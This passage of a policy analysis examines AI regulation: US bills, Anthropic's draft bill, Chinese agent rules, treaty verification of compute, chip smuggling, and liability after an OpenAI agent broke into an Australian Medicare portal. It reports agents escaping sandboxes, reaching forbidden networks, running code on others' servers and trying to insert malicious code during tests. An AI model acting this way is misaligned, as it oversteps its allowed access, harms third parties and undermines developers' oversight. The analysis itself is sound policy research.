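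However, the Secretary would have had to know what was happening, and SAFE's timetable makes that difficult. The emergency power would start almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. For those measures to have been in force on 8 May 2026, when the first agent tried to get online, the bill would have had to become law by 8 November 2024. Until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary could stop a dangerous test but would have to learn about it from the company, the states or the press.

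FRONTIER might have exposed the problem without requiring OpenAI to fix it. A verification organisation that examined the training systems could have criticised the login that many runs shared, but no federal standard would have prohibited it. The July version let Commerce suspend a model's development only over an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that agents roaming its own network did not pose such a risk, and the Secretary might not have won that argument until it was too late.

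A narrower bill was introduced in Congress soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes a supporter who compares such powers to brakes, which let cars go fast. The Department of Commerce would be a better choice to hold the power if its evaluators already knew the model. If Congress gave emergency powers to both departments, it should say which one decides, or a developer could receive conflicting orders during an incident.

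### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated a rival bill that would make it much harder for the government to stop a model. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

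These numbers resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to decide which risks a developer must assess and which incidents it must report. Anthropic's draft would instead use them to decide when the government may step in. A high threshold does more harm when used for that purpose, because officials who have to wait for proof of an imminent disaster have little time left to prevent it.

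"Imminent" is also an awkward test for rare but enormous accidents. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people:

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

That is 20 times the draft's figure of 50, but a judge could reasonably decide that something with a 1% chance of happening is not imminent.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could not block the model on its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm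 an order might do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft would not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model alone. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get an order against a developer than it is now.

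Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any standards to meet. The developers they examine could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects such auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The ban on results-based payment would not prevent this, because an auditor could still lose next year's contract by being too strict. The Commerce Department would have no power to correct the problem by setting standards for evaluators or defining a safe model.

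The breach of Hugging Face shows how much the draft would leave out. The harm was too small to meet the draft's threshold, as it was for most of SB 53's reporting triggers, so the government would have needed to persuade a court that far worse harm was imminent. Even with persuasive evidence, the 72-hour period would have started only when an evaluator finished its assessment, possibly weeks after the first warning.

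Anthropic says the draft puts into legal language the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, which it has promoted since June. A spokesperson called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. He wrote that some of its ideas on pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law.

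Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything a company would like, but thinks this one is a poor starting point for negotiations. The criticism is fair, because members of Congress would reasonably read a developer's own draft as the most regulation it could tolerate. Anthropic has since said it will revise the wording on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". Amodei's principles for legislation, published in late November, make the company's public position stricter than its draft.

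Hashim considers the draft better than the July version of FRONTIER on company security, and credits it with ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated research. Lawmakers could adopt those provisions without the court procedure.

### Overriding state law

Industry and many Republicans want a single national rule. The first draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower but would still have overridden California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were also planning to override state AI laws.

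Supporters argue that developers need one set of rules. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, praised the July bill for offering uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork. But the three state laws so far have much the same core, and a developer can usually satisfy several states by following the strictest. Repeated paperwork is a more realistic complaint. Congress could fix this by creating a single federal incident report that every state accepts, without cancelling any state's safety rules.

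Twenty organisations asked the Senate in September not to give up strong state laws in return for weaker federal ones. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calls for mandatory standards set by the government, with states free to go further. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could sue companies, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Critics worried that an administration friendly to a company could protect it by filing a weak case.

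Whether Congress should override state laws depends on what would replace them. FRONTIER has no binding safety standards, so an override would have removed state rules without supplying any of equal force, and Trahan was right to drop it. SAFE would supply stronger rules, but not for 18 months. If it overrode state law immediately, the new reporting duties in New York and Illinois would end long before federal evaluators started work. Congress could reasonably override a state rule once an equally strict federal rule is in force, provided that a regulator can update the federal rule. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, makes a similar point about Anthropic's draft, whose rules only Congress could strengthen.

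### Licensing and political pressure

OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Since then, the federal government has grown more worried about overregulation. Developers also have reason to fear a licensing office, because a president could use it to punish a company or extract favours.

Anthropic's experience makes this fear credible. The company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Hashim thinks the company wrote its draft bill mainly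 to protect itself from a capricious executive branch.

Officials could abuse a licensing power, but defeating MONITOR would not remove that danger. The administration already has an informal say over releases, without published criteria or a deadline, and officials can abuse that as easily as a licence. A law could make abuse harder by requiring the regulator to publish its tests in advance, decide within a fixed period and give written reasons that refer only to safety. It could also forbid the White House to intervene in a particular company's case.

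Courts should have a role, though a smaller one than in Anthropic's draft. The Senate negotiators were considering letting companies challenge a blocking decision in federal court. Lawmakers could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it. In a case like July's, the agents would have to stop before lawyers argued the case. The judge would check whether officials had credible evidence and followed the law, which wouldn't require expertise in AI.

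### Large and small developers

Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow may protect it from competitors. Critics of the June draft called it a "giveaway to the AI industry and a handful of trillion-dollar companies". The technology investor David Sacks makes almost the opposite complaint about Anthropic's bill. He says its threshold of 10^25 FLOP will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

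The two thresholds do give different answers. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be a frontier model in Anthropic's draft but not in the July version of FRONTIER. A fixed threshold will also catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year, a training run at the threshold would cost about a sixth as much after five years:

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

The July bill tied the heavier duties to spending, which addresses much of this objection, since a start-up would not need a full audit just because computing had become cheap. But a small company could still train a dangerous model for little money. To address this, a regulator could give models above the compute threshold a short capability test, and apply the heavier duties only to those that do well at hacking, weapons research or AI research.

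Licensing poses a greater risk to competition than reporting does. A six-month wait that a large company can survive may put a start-up with one product and eight months of money out of business. MONITOR could reduce this risk by reviewing smaller companies' applications first and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

### Building the capacity to test

All three bills depend on people and methods that are still scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that there is not yet an independent private market for checking AI systems, so the government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved private bodies. SAFE follows that order. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on outside organisations from the start. Unless the regulator licenses these organisations strictly, they could compete for customers in the way Bullock describes.

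OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework relied on severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits. The methods for these do not exist yet, so the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees the proposal as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. A government licence would have the same problem, because an official who has no reliable test for whether an agent will break out of its sandbox can only approve the model on trust or refuse it out of caution.

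The best argument for SAFE's 18-month wait is that standards for judging a model take time to write, but this does not apply to every part of the bill. Incident reports need little more than a form and someone to read it, and evaluators can start observing a company before their tests are complete. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days for some of its rules, about a third of SAFE's wait. Congress could require incident reports within 60 days of passing the law and place the first evaluators within 180 days, leaving only the technical standards for later.

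Passing these bills may take longer. Newsweek notes that the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 and that bills not passed by then lapse, so Schiff would have to reintroduce MONITOR a month after first introducing it. Democrats will control Congress, but a bill still needs the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. SAFE has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. If the new Congress passed SAFE on its first day and the president signed it immediately, most of the bill's measures would take effect in July 2028. That is more than a year after the earliest of the dates by which Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers.

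## China's rules for agents and limits between rival states

American law cannot govern training runs in China, but China has begun to write its own rules for agents. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the state planning commission and the industry ministry published a joint policy on how companies should develop and use agents, known for short as the Implementation Opinions.

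### The Implementation Opinions

Tang (2026) reports in *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* that the three bodies define agents as intelligent systems with abilities that include autonomous perception and memory. *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) lists features that separate agents from ordinary chatbots, including tool use, work across several platforms and coordination with other agents. Because the definition depends on abilities rather than training compute, it covers a start-up's small agent as well as a frontier developer's.

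The most concrete part, as described in Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), divides decisions into three categories: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users must have a right to know about the agent's own decisions and must keep final control over them. A company selling an agent that books travel would have to settle, for example, whether the agent may buy a ticket or only suggest one. An agent can make hundreds of small decisions in an hour, so the right to know about them will mean little until someone defines which ones matter. The three bodies also call for access controls, attack detection and protection of personal information.

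Much of the document promotes agents. It implements "AI Plus", a State Council policy to speed up the use of AI in almost every industry between 2025 and 2035. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) lists 19 priority uses, including in energy, healthcare, education and the courts. Caixin Global (2026) reports a goal of 70% adoption for smart devices and agents by 2027. A week earlier, the Five Eyes agencies had advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

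According to Hogan Lovells, the Opinions do not have the force of law. Any new binding duties would therefore have to come from later rules. The three bodies propose strong regulation for high-risk sectors and self-regulation elsewhere. On 22 May, China's standards authorities issued eight guidance documents on how agents connect with one another, which are included in Han Kun Law Offices' list of new regulations, *新法规目录* (2026). PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI law. In the meantime, a Chinese developer would be unwise to ignore the Opinions, because the bodies behind them also write and enforce binding rules.

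### Chinese rules before release

China's binding rules for generative AI mostly start when a company offers a service to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The Measures also set conditions on training, such as using data from lawful sources. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, though a developer may have to answer for its training data once it launches a chatbot.

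On paper, the Opinions go further, calling for safety and controllability during research and development as well as use. Ethics review may be a better way to oversee unreleased models. Since December 2023, China has required outside experts to re-examine research on highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. It now also has trial measures specifically for AI ethics review (Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026). An ethics committee can ask hard questions before a project starts, but it is poorly placed to notice if agents escape their sandbox.

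If the developer that caused the Hugging Face breach had been Chinese, the Opinions' advice on access controls might have led it to drop the shared login, but the Opinions set no penalty for ignoring that advice. The Interim Measures would have applied to a public chatbot built on a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind most of the agents in the attack. After the breach, officials would have had to rely on ordinary laws against hacking.

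### Would strict rules hand China the lead?

Many American politicians object that strict rules at home would let China win. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to outrace China and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", though the article disputes that there is a race America must win at all costs. Lobbyists made the same argument as Cruz for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic makes a more careful case for staying ahead, arguing that democracies could secure a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which would also help them engage Chinese experts on safety.

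How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead over China, and estimates of that lead vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bank JPMorganChase calls China "competitive at the model level". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a gap of one or two years and using smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep it from growing to four or five.

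Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. A simple example shows how much depends on this. Suppose both countries' companies advance at the same speed, with the Chinese six months behind, and an American law then halves the speed of American companies. If Chinese companies keep their old speed, they draw level in a year:

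6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

If having less to copy cuts their speed by a quarter, they need two years:

6 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 24 months

If it halves their speed, they never catch up.

There is little evidence on how far Chinese progress depends on American models. American security agencies have accused Moonshot of training Kimi-K3 partly on data from Claude, which supports the reply but doesn't show how good Kimi-K3 would have been without that data. The reply also gets weaker as the gap closes, because a company that has caught up has little left to copy. Until then, some limits would still leave plenty to copy. California's SB 27, for example, would let developers sell a new model on its first day.

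The length of a limit matters too. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use a model for AI research only once it is perhaps nine months old. If the best Chinese models are six months behind, Chinese researchers would have a better AI assistant than American ones under this limit, though fewer chips to run it on. Amodei's range of 60 to 90 days would avoid this.

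China's government may also have a different goal. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). The 70% adoption target fits that description, although individual Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government.

These numbers make a long pause by the United States alone hard to defend. Containment rules are much easier to defend, because a separate login for each training run and a second network barrier would barely slow a company down. Lifland and colleagues want to move from domestic limits on pace to international ones as early as possible, which raises the question of how rivals could check on each other.

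### What an agreement would have to verify

States that distrust each other will not accept limits backed only by a promise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification and has notoriously been violated by states.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty centred on verification, which the United States and China would lead through an executive council. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft's limit, so the treaty would prohibit training an equivalent model from scratch in the same way. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips at monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

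An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training. If a hidden cluster of 16 achieves 40% of that:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

The cluster would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the limit of 10^24. The cap therefore works well against large secret runs for now. But Scher and colleagues cite research that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. With methods three years newer, the cluster could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today using 1/27 of the compute, which would take about ten weeks.

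This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that states may also want to ban research that would undermine the checks, such as ways to spread one training run over many small sites. Policing what scientists may study is a serious drawback, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is normally a bad idea. They also concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet.

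### Which methods work today

An inspector has to find out where the chips are, how much computing they did and what the computing was for. The table lists the main methods and their status in 2026.

| Method | What it can establish | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each declared chip and where it should be | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for chips already sold |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Works now, but is intrusive and not continuous |
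| Video inspection | The same, from a distance | Mostly established |
| Timed location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | New |
| Audit of cloud companies | How much computing each customer received | New |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | That a declared run happened as described | Possible in principle; needs complete records |
| Cryptographic proof | That a computation was exactly as declared | Far too slow for large runs |

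*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates inspections as the most established method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says that states could use inspections now, but that they take a lot of labour. It finds that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

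Governments could register each new advanced chip as it leaves the production line, since few factories make them. Older chips are harder to register, and Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers to find them. They reject registering only new chips because a secret project could run on old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover consumer graphics cards and leaves open whether they could also be used to break an agreement.

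Timed checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 km away:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

That would rule out the nearest Chinese cities, which are about 2,000 km from Singapore. A slow response doesn't prove the chip is far away, because a poor connection also causes delay. The chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy, or another computer could respond in its place.

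To check how much computing a run used, inspectors could make the developer save its weights and data at regular points, then rerun a few stretches and compare the results. Suppose the developer has falsified 10% of 1,000 stretches. An inspector who reruns 20 at random will hit at least one of the false ones with this probability:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The test uses only 2% of the original compute. But it cannot detect a run that the developer never declared, so inspectors would also have to account for the time of every chip on the site. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to rerun anything, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* roughly estimates that they need 500,000 times as much computing as the work they prove. At that rate, one second of work would take nearly six days to prove on the same chip.

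The purpose of a training run is hardest to verify, especially for agents. Scher and colleagues would begin by separating chips that train models from chips that run them. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a chip's activity can look the same whether a model is attempting practice tasks or serving customers. Training an agent to book flights may also look the same as training it to break into servers. Inspectors would have to read the training tasks, which developers guard closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on simpler goals, such as showing that known chips are not running a large training run and that a model's evaluation results are authentic.

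A compute treaty would probably have prohibited OpenAI's research model, since training a frontier model takes far more than 10^24 FLOP. But if states had set the limit high enough to allow it, none of the methods in the table would have revealed that its agents were escaping their sandbox. An agreement that permits frontier training would also need containment rules and a duty to report escapes.

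### Megaspeed and the diversion of chips

American export controls already depend on knowing where chips are, and Megaspeed shows how difficult that is. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, the company came under suspicion partly because it had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed to need.

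On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so American firms now need a licence to sell to them. Officials usually refuse such licences (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not find that any diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

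In March, prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, but no court has yet tested the claims. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers over 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. One defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

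An indictment on 8 December made the first official link between Megaspeed and smuggling. It alleges that the defendants sent servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia. Speaking about smuggling in general, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believes people are smuggling computers containing its chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days earlier, he had said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

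The case exposes weak points in the controls even though no diversion has been proven. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records, but says it never received a formal warning (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The government took another 17 months to list Megaspeed. After the cut-off, Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A seller's refusal to supply a buyer evidently does little when the buyer can go to resellers.

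Inspections can fail too. According to the March indictment, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the server maker's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the replicas. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels would miss this. It would be better to choose machines at random, switch them on and verify each chip's identity using its built-in key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also suggests asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a buyer could not do if the chips were already in China.

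C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes also obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips through little-known intermediaries between July 2025 and January 2026. That is too few to train a frontier model, but more than three times as many as in the hidden cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow. The $510 million of servers in the March indictment would be worth about 1,000 such clusters and, at the same efficiency, could do one cluster's five years of work in less than two days.

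The United States licenses the export of some advanced chips to China. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, requires the buyer to show that it has adequate security procedures and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips' performance. A test before shipping cannot show where a chip is a year later. The bureau could make regular timed location checks a condition of each licence, and also require them for large sales to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. That would make diversion harder now and give the American and Chinese governments some experience with a method that a later treaty would need.

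## The Australian Medicare breach and liability across borders

Even a close ally of the United States may struggle to hold an American developer to account. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The Australian government learned of the breach from an email OpenAI sent in September.

### What happened, and why notice was late

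OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the model was in training at the time.

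OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) argues that the government's term "hack" goes further than the established facts. The portal gives the public aggregate health statistics, and OpenAI's public account mentioned only such statistics and internal file names. But the email supports the term, because an agent that runs its own instructions on someone else's server and writes a file there has broken in, even if the file is harmless.

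The table shows how long each step took, in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
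| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, then took at least 29 days to tell the victim. It published its long report on the Hugging Face breach during that wait, on 26 August. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have required OpenAI to notify the victim by 15 August at the latest. That is 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the breach, because most of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done.

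OpenAI also disclosed the breach through a poor channel. It emailed an address where the public reports security flaws and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate but describes OpenAI's later engagement as constructive. OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

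The government was slow too. PM&C found that its procedures work for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Services Australia also has a poor record of reporting breaches promptly. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after learning of them.

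### Australia's plans

Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. On 10 November, Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but acknowledged that its direct effects were minor.

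That day his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Until then, Australia depends largely on developers' goodwill, because the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

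Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI, and in September the government had left open the possibility of a law-enforcement response, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

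### Computer crime and intent

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data or unauthorised modification of data on a computer. The agent's test file might count as a modification. But *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access or modification. The people at OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending. OpenAI could also dispute whether the files were "restricted", since the agent entered through a public page that needed no password.

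British law has the same difficulty. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), written about the Hugging Face breach, says that the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised. Another offence in the Act covers recklessness and includes "causing an act to be done", but the law firm doubts that it applies to someone who sets an agent to work. The firm reads this offence as requiring a person to know that the act is unauthorised and to be reckless about the damage, so a developer unaware of the act would not be guilty of it.

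That defence depends on ignorance, so it would be much weaker for staff who saw an agent inside another organisation's server and let it continue. It also gives developers a perverse incentive not to look closely at what their agents do.

Australia's review suggested an offence that would avoid the problem of intent. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit a crime if it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

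Prosecutors would then have to prove what steps were reasonable and that OpenAI had not taken them. Parliament could instead require the company to prove that its precautions were adequate, as Australia already does for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. Shifting the burden would suit this case, because OpenAI's logs, training records and engineers are mostly out of Australia's reach. Police would need American help to get this evidence, and Sparke Helmore expects problems with jurisdiction and delay.

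### Data protection and the British enquiries

Under British and EU data-protection law, a personal data breach can be accidental, and the organisation responsible for the data must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. HSF Kramer concludes that these duties are the same whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

However, the duty falls on the victim, and only if the breach affects personal data. Rules like these would have achieved nothing in the Medicare case, where the victim didn't know about the breach and the agent apparently took no personal data. If an agent did collect personal data, a regulator would generally have to show that the developer had determined the purpose and means of collecting it to hold the developer responsible, which is hard when no employee wanted the data. An individual could instead sue in Australia for a serious invasion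 of privacy, but Sparke Helmore warns that they may not be able to get evidence of recklessness.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is testing how far its powers extend. On 8 October 2026 it said it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence.

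These enquiries are requests for information, and the ICO announced no finding that any of the four had broken the law. On the same day it published commitments from ten developers to change how they handle personal data, but those came from a separate two-year programme on model training. The ICO also has a formal investigation open into xAI's chatbot Grok, a more serious step than an enquiry.

The AI Security Institute may be the easiest of the four to examine, because its staff and records are in Britain. In the July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during the institute's own tests, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the worst of these, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute said it knew of no real-world harm.

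On 30 October the DRCF, a forum in which the ICO cooperates with the regulators of competition, finance and communications, issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The four regulators' joint statement explains how existing law applies to personal agents, which act on behalf of consumers. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of companies that launch such agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open", and criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services. Guidance on personal agents would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the agent was working for its own developer.

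Regulators in different countries can compare the answers they get from OpenAI, if their laws let them share confidential material. They will find it hardest to prove what the company knew and when, because each sees mainly what OpenAI chooses to send. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach may help, because a court there can order OpenAI to produce records, some of which could become public.

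PM&C also recommends encouraging frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage. Records and staff would then be within reach of Australian courts. But the government may hesitate to punish a developer whose investment it worked to attract.

### Negligence and product liability

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have and thereby caused a loss. HSF Kramer thinks courts can apply these familiar principles to agents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) likewise finds that AI largely fits traditional liability law, but *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that there are essential gaps, especially for model developers.

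The main difficulty is showing which precaution a reasonable developer would have taken against an act that nobody chose or predicted. The European think tank interface notes that agents' unpredictability makes it difficult to demonstrate that harm was preventable. Services Australia would have a fairly good answer, which is that OpenAI had some warning that its agents might exceed their limits. A team at the company had noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, about three weeks before the breach. OpenAI could reply that the two cases were unrelated. It could also argue that Services Australia lost only staff time, and courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss.

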